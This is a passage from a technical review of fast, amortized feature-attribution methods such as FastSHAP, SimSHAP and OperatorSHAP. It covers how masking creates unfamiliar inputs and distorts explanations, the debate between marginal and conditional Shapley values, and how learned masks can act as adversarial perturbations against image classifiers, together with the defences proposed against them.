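FastSHAP's loss has an unusual form, with its kernel, constraint and normalisation. Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Shapley Value Estimation*, show that minimising it amounts to minimising a distance to the Shapley values, though not the ordinary straight-line distance. Their method, SimSHAP, uses the ordinary distance. At each step it draws M subsets from the Shapley kernel, makes a rough estimate of the Shapley values from them and moves the explainer's output towards that estimate. For feature i the estimate is

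$$\tilde\phi_i=\frac{v(N)-v(\emptyset)}{d}+\frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M}a_i(S_k)\,v(S_k)$$

The coefficient aᵢ(S) is γ(d − |S|) if S contains feature i and −γ|S| if it doesn't. The constant γ is the sum of 1/(k(d − k)) for k from 1 to d − 1, which equals 1 for three features.

When each estimate uses only one subset, the targets are far from the Shapley values. For the film review, drawing {1} gives the target (1.93, −0.47, −0.47), and drawing {2, 3} gives (−1.67, 1.33, 1.33). But the average over all six subsets is exactly (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), so an explainer trained with squared error learns to predict that average. Every target has the correct total of 1, so SimSHAP needs no normalisation step.

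SimSHAP's loss is even less informative about accuracy than FastSHAP's. For this review, a perfect explainer would have an average loss of 3.93 with one subset per target, all of it due to noise in the targets. Zhang and colleagues report that SimSHAP's accuracy is comparable to conventional sampling methods and that it runs orders of magnitude faster. SimSHAP simplifies the estimation, but its v masks the input instead of using a surrogate, which leaves open how the target model handles incomplete inputs.

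In their 2024 work on stochastic amortization, Covert and colleagues generalised the idea. They fit a network by ordinary regression to rough estimates computed in advance with any standard method. If the estimates are unbiased, meaning that their errors average out to zero, then

$$\text{loss on noisy estimates}=\text{loss on exact values}+\text{variance of the noise}$$

The variance doesn't depend on the network, so the same network minimizes both losses and noise only slows training. Covert and colleagues got poor results with SGD-Shapley, an estimator known to be biased, but KernelSHAP and permutation sampling worked well.

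The accuracy test used a vision transformer, with KernelSHAP run for a million samples per image as the reference. The network's error was about the same as KernelSHAP's with 10,000 to 40,000 samples, although the estimates it was trained on used roughly a tenth as many. Training with FastSHAP's loss gave similar accuracy for the same total computation. ViT Shapley uses that loss, so its estimates are probably about as close. The 2022 paper's standard for convergence is more than 100,000 samples, so these explainers are good approximations but not yet equivalent to a converged run.

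The two approaches are equally accurate, so the choice between them is mostly practical. Stochastic amortization can reuse existing estimates, and it works for other attributions, including LIME's. LIME's scores proved harder to learn because their overall size varies from one image to the next. It is also hard to predict how much computation the training estimates will need for a given accuracy.

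### Inputs without a fixed set of features

All these explainers require every input to have the same features, but the inputs to models of physical systems often don't. A neural operator, for instance, can predict airflow around an object from measurements at 128 points or at 1,024, and the points may be in different places each time. An explainer network with one output per feature cannot explain such a model.

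In *OperatorSHAP*, Stiller, Czaja and colleagues (2026) train an explainer that outputs a density of importance over space, and they find a region's attribution by adding up the density inside it. The explainer is itself a neural operator, so it accepts any grid. They train it with FastSHAP's loss, but their normalisation divides the error in the total among grid cells in proportion to area. The theory comes from Aumann and Shapley's extension of the Shapley value to infinitely many players. Stiller and colleagues prove that this value exists for a common type of neural operator with smooth activation functions, and that Shapley values on finer and finer grids converge to it. The convergence proof keeps one set of masks fixed, whereas training uses a new set for each resolution.

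The next table shows the correlation with a near-converged reference computed from 300,000 model evaluations, on two of the simulated systems. For each system, the same OperatorSHAP explainer handles all three grids.

| System | Grid points | OperatorSHAP | KernelSHAP | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers' equation | 64 | 0.995 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| | 256 | 0.985 | 0.946 | 0.997 |
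| | 1,024 | 0.900 | 0.050 | 0.958 |
| Shallow water | 64 | 0.996 | 0.970 | 0.729 |
| | 256 | 0.964 | 0.927 | 0.915 |
| | 1,024 | 0.923 | 0.136 | 0.898 |

KernelSHAP fails on the finest grid because it gets only two evaluations per grid point. Integrated gradients, which adds up the model's gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one, does better than OperatorSHAP on Burgers' equation and worse on shallow water. But it needs gradients, and it returns zero everywhere when explaining a yes-or-no decision. OperatorSHAP's correlations for such decisions ranged from 0.83 to 0.99 on these two systems.

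A high correlation does not rule out errors in the size of the attributions. On the finest grids, OperatorSHAP's normalised error was 0.48 for Burgers' equation and 0.53 for shallow water, where attributing zero everywhere would give an error of 1. The explainer identifies the right regions on these grids but estimates the size of their attributions only roughly.

The exact density is known for a few simple equations, so OperatorSHAP can be tested on them without sampling. Its density matched the exact one on the heat equation. On an equation for a substance carried along by a current, it correctly marked where the substance had come from, but its largest value was a spike at the point where the prediction was made. Stiller and colleagues trace the spike to connections in the target model that pass the input at each point directly to the output. If they are right, the spike reflects a real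 flaw in the target model.

Training OperatorSHAP saves time overall only after 11,000 to 370,000 explanations, depending on the system and on the slower method it replaces. That is far more than FastSHAP needed on Imagenette, and Stiller and colleagues acknowledge that few people outside industry will need so many explanations of an unchanged model.

### FastSHAP's loss against direct regression

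*GRAIL* compares two ways of training a fast explainer and gets better results by computing attributions first, the step FastSHAP was designed to avoid. It explains time series such as heartbeats in terms of named regions, for example the sharp spike when the heart's main chambers contract. A generator hides a region by replacing it with a plausible alternative. The attributions are Owen values, a version of Shapley values for features that come in groups. Computing them takes 2.7 to 12.5 seconds per signal, so the paper also describes two fast networks. One is trained with FastSHAP's loss, and the other is trained on Owen values computed for 400 to 1,000 signals.

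The scores below are rank correlations between each region's attribution and the change in the target model's output when the generator replaces that region.

| Heart recordings | Exact Owen values | Network trained on Owen values | Network trained with FastSHAP's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECG | 0.828 | 0.776 | 0.556 |
| LUDB | 0.657 | 0.533 | 0.381 |

On signals held out from training, the outputs of the network trained on Owen values had correlations of 0.75 to 0.99 with the computed values. The network takes 9 to 35 milliseconds per signal.

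The large gap between the two networks may not be due to the loss alone, because the better network also receives the region boundaries and a profile of how the target model's output changes when parts of the signal are hidden. Computing that profile requires querying the target model for each new signal, whereas FastSHAP's explainers query it only for the two values needed for normalisation. To isolate the effect of the loss, both networks would need the same inputs.

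On artificial signals, the network trained with FastSHAP's loss failed. On one set it scored −0.18, where the exact values scored 0.62. Its training filled hidden regions with pieces of other signals while the test used the generator, but this mismatch explains little of the failure, because training with the generator changed the score by only about 0.01. *GRAIL* attributes the failure to the target model, whose response to a replaced region in these signals is close to random, leaving little for a network to learn. The amount of data may also have contributed, since these networks trained on only 200 signals, compared with more than 9,000 photographs for FastSHAP on Imagenette.

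## Do these explainers exploit inputs the classifier never saw in training?

The explainers described so far learn from a target model's outputs on inputs with parts hidden, and those outputs are less trustworthy than the ones on complete inputs. A classifier trained only on whole photographs has had no training examples with a third of the patches blacked out. It still gives every class a probability for such an image, but that probability depends on how the network happens to extrapolate.

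Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, illustrate the problem with a version of BERT that learns from a dictionary to label single words as positive or negative. They imagine explaining a prediction by replacing the word with BERT's mask token, which never appears in the dictionary, and measuring the drop in score. Suppose two copies of the model, trained from different random starting weights, both give "superb" a score of 0.95, but one gives the mask token 0.5 and the other 0.9. The importance of "superb" is 0.45 in the first copy and 0.05 in the second, although both learned the same thing about the word.

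According to an older objection, which Hase and colleagues trace to Hooker and colleagues, nobody can tell whether the missing information or the unfamiliar input caused a drop in performance. Hase and colleagues find this objection too weak. They argue that the cause is clear for a single trained model, because someone replaced the features and the output changed. They object instead that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data, but the random seed and training settings partly determine the model's output on unfamiliar inputs.

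### How much masking distorts predictions

Hase and colleagues trained ten copies each of BERT and RoBERTa, a related language model, on two text classification tasks. They then hid the same randomly chosen words in five different ways, so any difference in accuracy had to come from the method of hiding. Blocking attention to the hidden words and replacing them with the mask token kept accuracy highest. Replacing the words' internal vectors with zeros lowered accuracy by up to 10.45 points more. Filling the gaps with plausible words and averaging the predictions, which is meant to approximate the conditional value, was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method. But accuracy is only a proxy for how familiar the inputs are to the classifier, and plausible words may lower it by supplying false evidence.

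They also trained new BERT models on both the complete texts and versions that kept only 5% to 50% of the words, which they call counterfactual training. This raised accuracy on masked texts by up to 22.9 points and nearly erased the differences between the methods of hiding words. Much of the original loss in accuracy therefore came from the models not having been trained on masked texts, not from the missing words. Across six data sets, counterfactual training lowered accuracy on complete texts by 0.7 points.

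Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out 16 × 16 patches in ImageNet photographs and recorded the predictions of ResNet-50. With half of each photograph hidden, the predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. The classifier seems to respond to the pattern of black squares. Its predictions changed quickly even when the least salient patches were removed first, and with a quarter of the image hidden, the new predictions were largely unrelated to the original ones. Mean-colour and random-colour fills gave similar results. Blurring reduced this missingness bias, but people could still roughly make out the objects in fully blurred photographs.

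A small vision transformer did much better. It processes an image as a set of patches, so Jain and colleagues could leave out the hidden patches instead of painting over them. The transformer kept its original predictions with large parts of the image missing, and when a prediction did change, the new class tended to be related to the old one. Some of this advantage comes from the architecture, since the same transformer with blacked-out patches was still much less biased than ResNet-50, though more biased than with the patches left out.

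Leaving patches out works only with masks of 0 and 1, so Jain and colleagues could not use it for masks optimised by gradient descent. It doesn't work with AHA's soft masks for the same reason. FastSHAP doesn't have this problem because it samples whole subsets, and ViT Shapley already removes patches in much the same way.

The bias also affects explanations. Jain and colleagues used LIME with eight fill colours to explain ResNet-50's predictions, and the top patches for different colours agreed little more than random choices would. They then removed the top patches from four explanations: ResNet-50's own, one from a copy trained with another seed, one from the transformer, and a random one. All four removals changed ResNet-50's predictions at about the same rate. The transformer's predictions changed most often when the patches came from its own explanation, and removing random patches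 had little effect.

More recent tests find the same weakness in medical models. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, tested a vision transformer on medical images, the language model Llama-3.1-8B on medical questions, and XGBoost, a tree-based model, on tables of medical data. On brain scans, black patches pushed the transformer towards "healthy", in one example while the tumour was still visible. To measure the bias, they compare how often the model predicts each class with and without masking:

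$$\text{bias}=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\text{class frequencies on masked inputs}\,\Vert\,\text{class frequencies on complete inputs}\big)$$

If a model classifies 50% of complete scans and 90% of masked scans as healthy, the bias is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37.

Their remedy, MCal, leaves the model unchanged and applies a linear correction to its class scores. They fit the correction so that the prediction on a masked input matches the prediction on the complete one. MCal consistently reduced the bias and was competitive with retraining the model. For the brain scans, the patches that LIME and SHAP ranked highest also preserved the prediction better when shown alone. At least part of the bias therefore seems to be a simple shift towards certain classes. But the bias measure compares only overall class frequencies. A model that labelled masked scans at random in the right proportions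 would have zero bias, so a low value doesn't show that the model uses the remaining evidence.

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study of breast scans, notes that perturbation tests depend on the size of the hidden regions as well as the fill, and on whether the test tracks the predicted class or the correct one.

### Two features that always agree

A small example shows how strongly an explanation can depend on outputs that no data constrain. Let the target model be

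$$f=x_1+100\,(x_1-x_2)$$

and suppose that x₁ always equals x₂ in the data, with both equal to 1 or −1 equally often. The bracket is then always zero, so on real inputs the model just returns x₁. The number 100 could be anything, and no test on real data would reveal it.

The output for the input (1, 1) is 1. The table compares setting the hidden feature to 0 with conditional filling, where the visible feature determines the hidden one.

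| Features known (S) | v(S), fill value 0 | v(S), conditional filling |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 101 | 1 |
| 2 | −100 | 1 |
| 1, 2 | 1 | 1 |

With a fill value of 0, feature 1 adds 101 and feature 2 adds −100 in either order, so their Shapley values are 101 and −100. With conditional filling, whichever feature comes first adds 1 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 0.5. Both pairs add up to 1, as they should. The values of 0.5 assume that the features average zero. If they were 0 or 1 equally often, v(∅) would be 0.5 and each feature would get 0.25.

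Replacing the 100 with any number k changes the fixed-fill values to 1 + k and −k, while the conditional values stay at 0.5. The marginal value equals the fill-of-0 value here because it pairs x₁ = 1 with values of x₂ that average zero.

Whether 101 and −100 are wrong depends on what they are meant to explain. They describe the formula accurately, since raising x₂ by 1 while holding x₁ fixed would lower the output by 100. If the features are readings from two sensors and the second fails and reads 0, the output will jump to 101, a risk that the fixed-fill values show but the conditional values don't. As an account of ordinary predictions, however, 101 and −100 suggest two huge opposing influences that have never affected any real output.

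### Inheriting errors and seeking them

A regression explainer's attributions reflect whatever value function it is trained on. FastSHAP would learn attributions of 101 and −100 from this example with a fill value of 0, but 0.5 and 0.5 with an accurate surrogate model, and its loss does not favour either result.

Jethani and colleagues tested FastSHAP with three value functions on the bank marketing data, which have 17 features. One used a surrogate model, another used the marginal value, and the third filled in fixed values, using the mean of each numerical feature and the most common value of each categorical one. For all three, sampling methods needed at least 200 model evaluations, and sometimes nearly 1,000, to match FastSHAP's accuracy on the same value function.

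FastSHAP thus reproduced all three value functions about equally well, including the two that run the model on unrealistic records. But the test covers only one tabular dataset, and a more erratic value function may be harder to learn, as *GRAIL* suggests for its artificial signals.

A search explainer chooses which masks to apply, and its loss rewards those that change the output most. If it must keep the output of f high while showing only one feature, it learns to hide x₂, which raises the output from 1 to 101. If it must instead lower the output sharply by hiding one feature, it learns to hide x₁, which gives −100. Either way, training leads the explainer to an input where f behaves as it never does on the data. With conditional filling, the two masks would score the same.

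Many small errors can have the same effect as one large error when an explainer searches for the best mask, because search selects the largest error, whereas regression averages the errors out. For example, 100 masks might hide nothing relevant but still shift the classifier's output, because they are unfamiliar, by random amounts with a standard deviation of 0.1. The average shift will typically be within about 0.01 of zero, while the largest will be about 0.25 if the shifts are normally distributed.

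Hase and colleagues compared their parallel local search with LIME. Their search repeatedly alters a mask and keeps the changes that improve the score, while LIME fits a linear model to the outputs for random masks. Each method could run the model about 1,000 times per text. The table gives comprehensiveness in percentage points, which is how much confidence drops after the chosen words are deleted, for ordinary models and for models with counterfactual training.

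| Data set | LIME, ordinary | LIME, counterfactual | Search, ordinary | Search, counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 52.0 | 36.3 | 72.8 | 47.8 |
| Evidence Inference | 47.6 | 34.0 | 56.3 | 38.7 |
| FEVER | 33.9 | 22.1 | 37.7 | 24.1 |
| MultiRC | 39.8 | 28.6 | 40.0 | 27.0 |
| SNLI | 82.2 | 75.3 | 88.0 | 86.2 |

Search and LIME both scored lower on every data set when the models had learned to handle masked texts. Hase and colleagues conclude that the scores are easier to optimise when inputs are unfamiliar, because it is easier to find sets of words that push the model's confidence to 0 or 1. Search's scores fell more than LIME's on four of the five data sets, but the difference was large only on BoolQ.

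On SNLI, Hase and colleagues tried random subsets containing 5% to 50% of the words and kept the best. On average, ordinary models were 1.5 points more confident with the best subsets than with the complete text, while models with counterfactual training were 15.4 points less confident. LIME's subsets also did worse after this training, but by only 7 points. This measure changed little on the other datasets.

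This is the pattern we would expect if search exploits unfamiliar inputs, but the evidence is indirect. Counterfactual training also changes the model. A model that has learned to classify texts from a few words may actually depend less on any particular word, which would lower the comprehensiveness of good explanations too. The comparison also includes no amortized explainer. Hase and colleagues tried a learned model in early experiments but left it out because it did far worse than LIME and the gradient methods.

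An amortized explainer uses the same weights to produce masks for every image, so it can exploit only classifier errors that recur across images, whereas a search on a single input can also exploit errors specific to that input. The results for ResNet-50 suggest that recurring errors exist, since black patches push many different photographs towards the same few classes. If an explainer is trained to make the prediction collapse, almost any mask that hides enough patches would then score well, and the training would do less to teach the explainer to locate the object being classified.

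Jain and colleagues also optimised masks for ResNet-50 one image at a time, following Fong and Vedaldi, with black as the fill. Removing the patches these masks marked changed predictions no faster than removing random ones. This result shows that a deletion test with black patches can barely distinguish a good mask from a bad one on this classifier. It isn't an example of successful exploitation, because the masks did no better than chance.

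The risk is probably greatest when most of the image is hidden. FEX's reward favours nearly empty images, which are especially unlike ordinary photographs. Dabkowski and Gal's random fills make it harder to exploit the effects of any one fill, but they still produce unfamiliar images. A mask can also contain finely crafted patterns, but the risk exists without them.

### What a surrogate model changes

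A surrogate model is trained on masked inputs, so they are not new to it. In the two-feature example, the surrogate learns to output 1 when x₂ = 1 and x₁ is hidden, because the target model output 1 for every training input with x₂ = 1.

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, measured how well different value functions predict the target model's output from a partly hidden input. On handwritten digits, the mean squared error was 0.012 for a surrogate and 0.045 for filling the gaps with pixels from other digits. On a survey of drug use with ten yes-or-no features, they could compute the lowest possible error, 0.0436, and the surrogate reached 0.0441.

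A surrogate may protect a search explainer less well than it protects FastSHAP, whose surrogate trains on the same distribution of random subsets that the explainer later uses. A search explainer moves towards particular masks, such as one solid region around a dog, which almost never arise when patches are hidden at random. The surrogate's output may be unreliable on those masks too, and the explainer's loss would still reward masks that exploit its errors.

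Using a surrogate also changes what the explanation describes. A feature that the target model ignores can still get credit if, for example, it duplicates a column the model uses. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) reject conditional filling for this reason in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*.

The attributions depend least on the target model when it is very accurate. Suppose f(x) equals the true probability of the class given all the features. Averaging f over the plausible values of the hidden features then gives

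$$v(S)=p(y\mid x_S)$$

which is the true probability of the class given the visible features, and f no longer appears in it. Any two models this accurate get the same attributions, however they compute their outputs. On the drug survey, Frye and colleagues found that a random forest's average conditional attributions agreed with those from 1,024 separately trained forests, one for each subset of features. They see this as an advantage, because the attributions show which features predict the outcome. For someone inspecting one particular classifier, it is a limitation.

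Hase and colleagues avoid the separate surrogate by training the target model itself on counterfactual inputs. The explanation then describes the model in use, but this approach works only for people who can retrain the model and accept that it will change slightly.

### Intervening on the model or staying on the data

Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal value is the right quantity in principle, not just an easily computed approximation of the conditional value. They distinguish the features of a real object from the numbers entered into a program. For instance, a user can change the height in a patient record and leave the weight alone. The average effect of setting the height this way depends on the ordinary distribution of weights, which the marginal value uses.

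In their experiments with linear models, the marginal value came closer to the correct attribution. But they defined the correct attribution as a feature's coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean, which is the marginal Shapley value for a linear model. The experiments therefore don't help decide which definition to use.

Frye and colleagues reply that running a neural network on unrealistic combinations is not a controlled study of how it works. In one of their tests, a normal record has 20 features that are all near 0 or all near 1. In an outlier, the first five are near the opposite value from the rest. A standard outlier detector classified every case correctly, so a correct explanation should rank those five features highest. The marginal value failed to do so in a quarter of cases with the least noise and in two-thirds with the most. The conditional value failed far less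 often. The marginal value fails here because combining features from two normal records, one near 0 and one near 1, can create an outlier.

They also trained a network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then fine-tuned it not to respond to changes in the column for sex. The fine-tuned network made the same prediction as the original for 98.5% of people, but its marginal Shapley value for sex fell to zero. The conditional values were similar for both networks. Someone using the marginal value to check for discrimination would have concluded that the problem was gone, although the predictions had hardly changed.

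The conditional value can also mislead in the opposite direction. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model to predict mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. The conditional value assigned some credit to body mass index, which the model never received. They note that this can help reveal a model's hidden dependence on a sensitive attribute, but that ordinary correlation analysis can also find features that stand in for one.

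Chen and colleagues argue that the right choice between marginal and conditional values depends on the application. In one example, they took a model that predicts loan defaults and replaced each applicant's top-ranked features with average values. The predicted risk fell much faster when features were ranked by marginal value. The model was linear in the log-odds, so the marginal value directly measures the effect of this replacement and was almost certain to do better. In the other example, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The conditional value found more of the 40 because it also gave credit to genes that the model had left out in favour of correlated ones.

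Sarpong and Commey report that Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer the conditional value for risk management, because the marginal value can produce implausibly large attributions for highly correlated features, such as 101 and −100. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) finds serious problems with both, since the conditional value requires a model of how the features are related and the marginal value relies on unfamiliar inputs. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a third option for when the causal relations between features are known. This option separates a feature's direct effect on the prediction from its effect through other features.

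For tabular data, the marginal value suits questions about the model itself, such as whether it uses a particular column, which entries would change a loan decision, or what happens when a sensor fails. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) adds that users and regulators may want to know how a deployed model performs on hypothetical cases, including unrealistic ones. The conditional value is better for asking what evidence supports a prediction, which features stand in for a protected attribute, or which genes deserve further study.

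For images, the case for intervening is weaker. Changing one entry in a loan application produces another possible application, but few people need to know how a classifier responds to a dog covered in black squares. Filling removed pixels with a fixed value also differs from Janzing and colleagues' proposal, which averages over values that occur in the data. With a vision transformer, researchers can leave patches out and still query the target model. In Jain and colleagues' tests, a transformer retrained with half its patches missing behaved much like the original, so a transformer may not need a surrogate. Convolutional networks can't leave patches out this way, so a surrogate is often the most practical choice for them, even though it may credit evidence that the classifier did not use.

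## Can a learned mask act as an adversarial attack on the classifier?

Black squares can change ResNet-50's predictions even though nobody designed them to. A mask optimised by gradient descent can change the prediction far more while changing the photograph far less. Dabkowski and Gal describe a photograph that a classifier confidently labels "tabby cat". An adversarial mask makes barely visible changes to the pixels, and the classifier no longer recognises the cat. The mask is worthless as an explanation because the whole cat is still visible and nothing indicates which parts of it the classifier used.

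Fong and Vedaldi found more visible patterns when they fitted masks to single images. One mask added swirls along the rim of a cup. Another was supposed to hide a pole but produced sharp shapes in the sky instead. Fong and Vedaldi accept that such patterns reveal something real about the network, but they wanted to explain its behavior in ordinary use, where images like these almost never occur.

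### Why tiny changes add up

A linear classifier shows how a learned mask can act as an adversarial attack. Suppose a photograph has 224 × 224 = 50,176 pixels, and the score for "cat" is a constant plus a contribution from each pixel, either +0.01 or −0.01 at random. The mask blends pixels toward black, so dimming a pixel by 5% removes 5% of its contribution. If the mask dims only the roughly 25,088 pixels with positive contributions, the score falls by 25,088 × 0.01 × 0.05, or about 12.5. If the score is the log-odds of "cat" and the probability starts at 99.9%, it ends below 0.4%.

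No pixel changes by more than 5%. The total effect on the classifier's score is large because the mask treats every pixel separately, so thousands of tiny changes all push the score in the same direction.

Now suppose the mask must have the same value throughout each block of 16 × 16 pixels. The 256 contributions in a block mostly cancel, which typically leaves a total of about 0.16 in one direction or the other. Dimming the blocks with positive totals by 5% lowers the score by only about 0.6, and the probability stays at 99.8%. For blocks k pixels wide, the fall is roughly 10/k:

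| Width of each block | Fall in the score from 5% dimming |
|---|---|
| 1 pixel | 12.5 |
| 4 pixels | 2.5 |
| 8 pixels | 1.2 |
| 16 pixels | 0.6 |
| 32 pixels | 0.3 |

A coarse mask can still hide real evidence, because evidence concentrated in one place doesn't cancel out. If each of the 256 pixels in a block over the cat's face contributed +0.01, hiding that block would lower the score by 2.56, and a coarse mask could do this as well as a fine one.

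A loss whose only penalty is on area would be about the same for the attack and the useful mask. Dimming 25,088 pixels by 5% adds as much to the area penalty as hiding 1,254 pixels completely, which is about five blocks. Hiding five blocks of solid evidence would also lower the score by about 12.5.

A network's output is nearly linear for small enough changes to the input, so small effects can add up in the same way, even though real classifiers are not linear and neighbouring pixels in a photograph are related.

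### What each defence blocks

In the linear example, about half of the neighbouring pairs of mask values differ by 0.05, so the smoothness penalty is about 125. A sharp-edged square that hides the same area has a slightly higher penalty, about 142, because small differences add very little once squared. If the square's edges fade over ten pixels, its penalty drops to about 14. The penalty can therefore favour a solid region over a faint pattern, but it does so by blurring the region.

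Low-resolution masks limit the pattern directly. Dabkowski and Gal's masks have a quarter of the photograph's resolution, and Fong and Vedaldi's 28 × 28 masks have an eighth. In the linear example, blocks 4 and 8 pixels wide would reduce the fall from 12.5 to about 2.5 and 1.2, respectively. But a coarse mask can't trace thin objects such as fence wires.

Fong and Vedaldi also shift the image slightly at random during optimisation. In the linear example, a mask fitted to one alignment has no effect on average after a one-pixel shift, because neighbouring contributions have unrelated signs. This defence works against patterns that depend on exact pixel positions, but barely affects a mask over a whole face.

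Random fill values make the effect of a faint mask unpredictable. If every pixel in the linear example were mid-grey, the mask that lowers the score by 12.5 with a black fill would raise it by 12.5 with a white one. Dabkowski and Gal use a strongly blurred copy of the photograph as the fill in half of the cases and a random colour with added noise in the rest. Sharp new patterns are especially hard to create with a blurred fill, and Fong and Vedaldi also had more trouble with constant and noisy fills than with blur. Dabkowski and Gal report that random fills greatly improved their masks, but they give no figures.

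AHA's training squares are at least 8 pixels wide, so finer patterns have little effect on the loss. Its grids are random, so a pattern gains no advantage by suiting one particular grid. To discourage isolated peaks, Schinagl and colleagues smooth the attribution map with an averaging filter and penalise the squared difference between the smoothed map and the original.

These measures still allow patterns of large squares, which can mislead a classifier such as ResNet-50. Random grids gave AHA slightly better deletion and insertion scores than fixed grids. But a successful attack would also improve those scores, so the comparison doesn't show that random grids prevent attacks.

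### Filtering the gradients

Wagner, Köhler and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, wanted masks detailed enough to show small lesions in medical images, which ruled out coarse or heavily smoothed ones. Instead, they restrict what the mask may do inside the classifier. If h(x) is a neuron's activation on the original image and h(e) its activation on the masked image e, then for positive activations they require

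$$0\le h(e)\le h(x)$$

Each neuron detects some feature at some position. Under the rule, masking may weaken a feature already in the photograph but may not create a new one. For example, if a neuron that detects wheels doesn't respond to a photograph of a lizard, it must not respond to the masked photograph either. Wagner and colleagues enforce this approximately by discarding any gradient that passes through a neuron outside its limits. The classifier stays the same, and the rule has no strength setting to tune.

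They tested the defence on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and four classifiers. For each photograph, they started from a blank image and optimised a mask to reveal "evidence" for the class that the classifier ranked least likely. Without the defence, this succeeded for 100% of the photographs on all four classifiers. In one case, a masked photograph of an agama lizard was classified as a limousine with a probability of 1. With the defence, the success rate was 0.2% for VGG16 and zero for AlexNet, ResNet50 and GoogLeNet.

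The undefended result also shows that a keep term alone does not prevent adversarial masks. Wagner and colleagues optimised their masks to maximise such a term, and the masks produced evidence for a class that wasn't in the photograph. Their masks were unusually unconstrained, though, with a separate value for each colour of each pixel and no penalty on size.

The test covers masks that create a class, but the tabby-cat mask destroys one. A mask can destroy a class by slightly weakening many real features, which the rule permits. The faint mask in the linear example creates no new features. The success rates above therefore don't show how well gradient filtering prevents attacks that destroy a class.

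Wagner and colleagues report a deletion score of 0.064 on ResNet50, compared with 0.108 for RISE, and credit the fine detail of their masks. They may be right, but a fine adversarial pattern would also lower the score.

*HyenaPixel* (2024), a paper on image classifiers, later used the same filter on several architectures, including transformers. It again fitted one mask per image. Researchers could also use the filter to train AHA, but not FEX, which works without the target model's gradients.

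### Does amortization protect against attacks?

Dabkowski and Gal argue that training one network for all images is a defence against adversarial masks. The network has to produce masks for thousands of photographs with the same weights, so it has less freedom to adapt to individual pixels than a mask fitted to a single photograph. They concede that a network could learn adversarial masks in theory, but expect this to be difficult in practice because its architecture makes some patterns more likely than others. The paper on DiffMask, an explainer for language models, also argues that amortization (training one network across many inputs) protects against overfitting.

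The linear example suggests that the protection is limited. Each contribution is a fixed weight multiplied by a pixel's brightness, which is never negative. The positive contributions therefore come from the same pixels in every photograph, so an explainer network would only have to learn a single mask to attack all the photographs.

Research on universal adversarial perturbations has found single fixed patterns that change a deep classifier's predictions on many different photographs when added to the pixels. An explainer can adapt its mask to each photograph, but the mask can only blend pixels with the fill, and it may also have to be smooth or coarse. Universal perturbations show that a classifier's weaknesses can recur across images, but not that a given explainer will exploit them.

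Żołna and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They trained a masking network against one fixed ResNet-50, without a smoothness penalty, and describe the resulting masks as adversarial. The differences between neighbouring mask values totalled about 7,000 per mask, compared with 2,500 for a network trained against a pool of classifiers. The fixed-classifier masks also contained more intermediate values, while the other network's values were mostly close to 0 or 1. Both networks produced masks at a quarter of the photograph's resolution, so reduced resolution and amortization together did not prevent the problem.

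Phang and colleagues also warn that a masking network can learn to disrupt a fixed classifier. This could explain why the masking networks they trained with a fixed classifier localised objects so badly when the loss had only a hidden-region term.

Dabkowski and Gal's masks look clean and follow objects closely. But their method combined amortization with random fills, a smoothness penalty, a keep term and low-resolution masks, so their results do not show how much amortization contributed. Amortization probably hinders attacks that depend on the details of a single photograph, but still allows attacks that work on many.

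None of the studies of trained explainers discussed so far reports how often their masks are adversarial. Żołna and colleagues give examples and averages over many masks, and Wagner and colleagues' rate of 100% applies to masks optimised for one image at a time. Researchers could adapt Wagner and colleagues' test by using a trained explainer to produce a mask for a class that the photograph doesn't contain, then counting how often the visible region makes the classifier predict that class. They would also need to test masks for classes that are present, because an explainer might learn to return empty masks for absent classes and still produce adversarial masks for present ones.

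### Changing the fill

Applying the same mask with a different fill can reveal an attack. A mask that completely covers a cat should hide it whether the fill is black, grey or the colour of the background. But if the mask's effect depends on a pattern of slightly darker pixels, a different fill may remove that effect.

Żołna and colleagues' experiment with nearby colours was a test of this kind. They see the recovery in accuracy as confirmation that the fixed-classifier masks were adversarial, but masks that left gaps over the object could give the same result.

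AHA's results are more stable. Its deletion scores for ViT-B/16 are about half of Grad-CAM's with all three fills:

| Fill | AHA | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.120 | 0.254 |
| Mean colour | 0.133 | 0.280 |
| Blurred photograph | 0.162 | 0.323 |

The advantage is too consistent to come from an attack that works with only one of these fills, but it could come from an attack that works with all three. Testing with a fill not used in training would therefore be a stronger test.

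A result that changes with the fill doesn't prove there was an attack, because the fill itself can suggest a class. Dabkowski and Gal note that a green fill could look like grass and raise the probability of "giraffe".

### Cropping instead of masking

Dabkowski and Gal avoid fill values altogether by cropping. They draw the smallest rectangle that contains the whole salient region, cut it out of the original photograph, stretch it to the classifier's input size and run the classifier. The mask's values don't touch the pixels inside the crop, so any faint pattern disappears. The score is

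$$s=\log(\max(a,\,0.05))-\log p$$

where a is the crop's share of the image area and p is the probability of the requested class. Lower is better. A crop that covers 30% of the photograph and gives a probability of 0.8 scores −0.98, while the whole photograph with the same probability scores 0.22. A faint pattern spread across the photograph gains nothing, because the rectangle around it is the whole photograph. The minimum of 0.05 keeps tiny crops from receiving extremely low scores.

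These are the average scores on ImageNet with GoogLeNet as the classifier:

| Source of the crop | Crop score |
|---|---|
| Human-drawn boxes | 0.284 |
| Dabkowski and Gal's network | 0.318 |
| Excitation Backprop | 0.415 |
| Gradient | 0.451 |
| Central box, half the image | 0.645 |
| Whole image | 1.366 |

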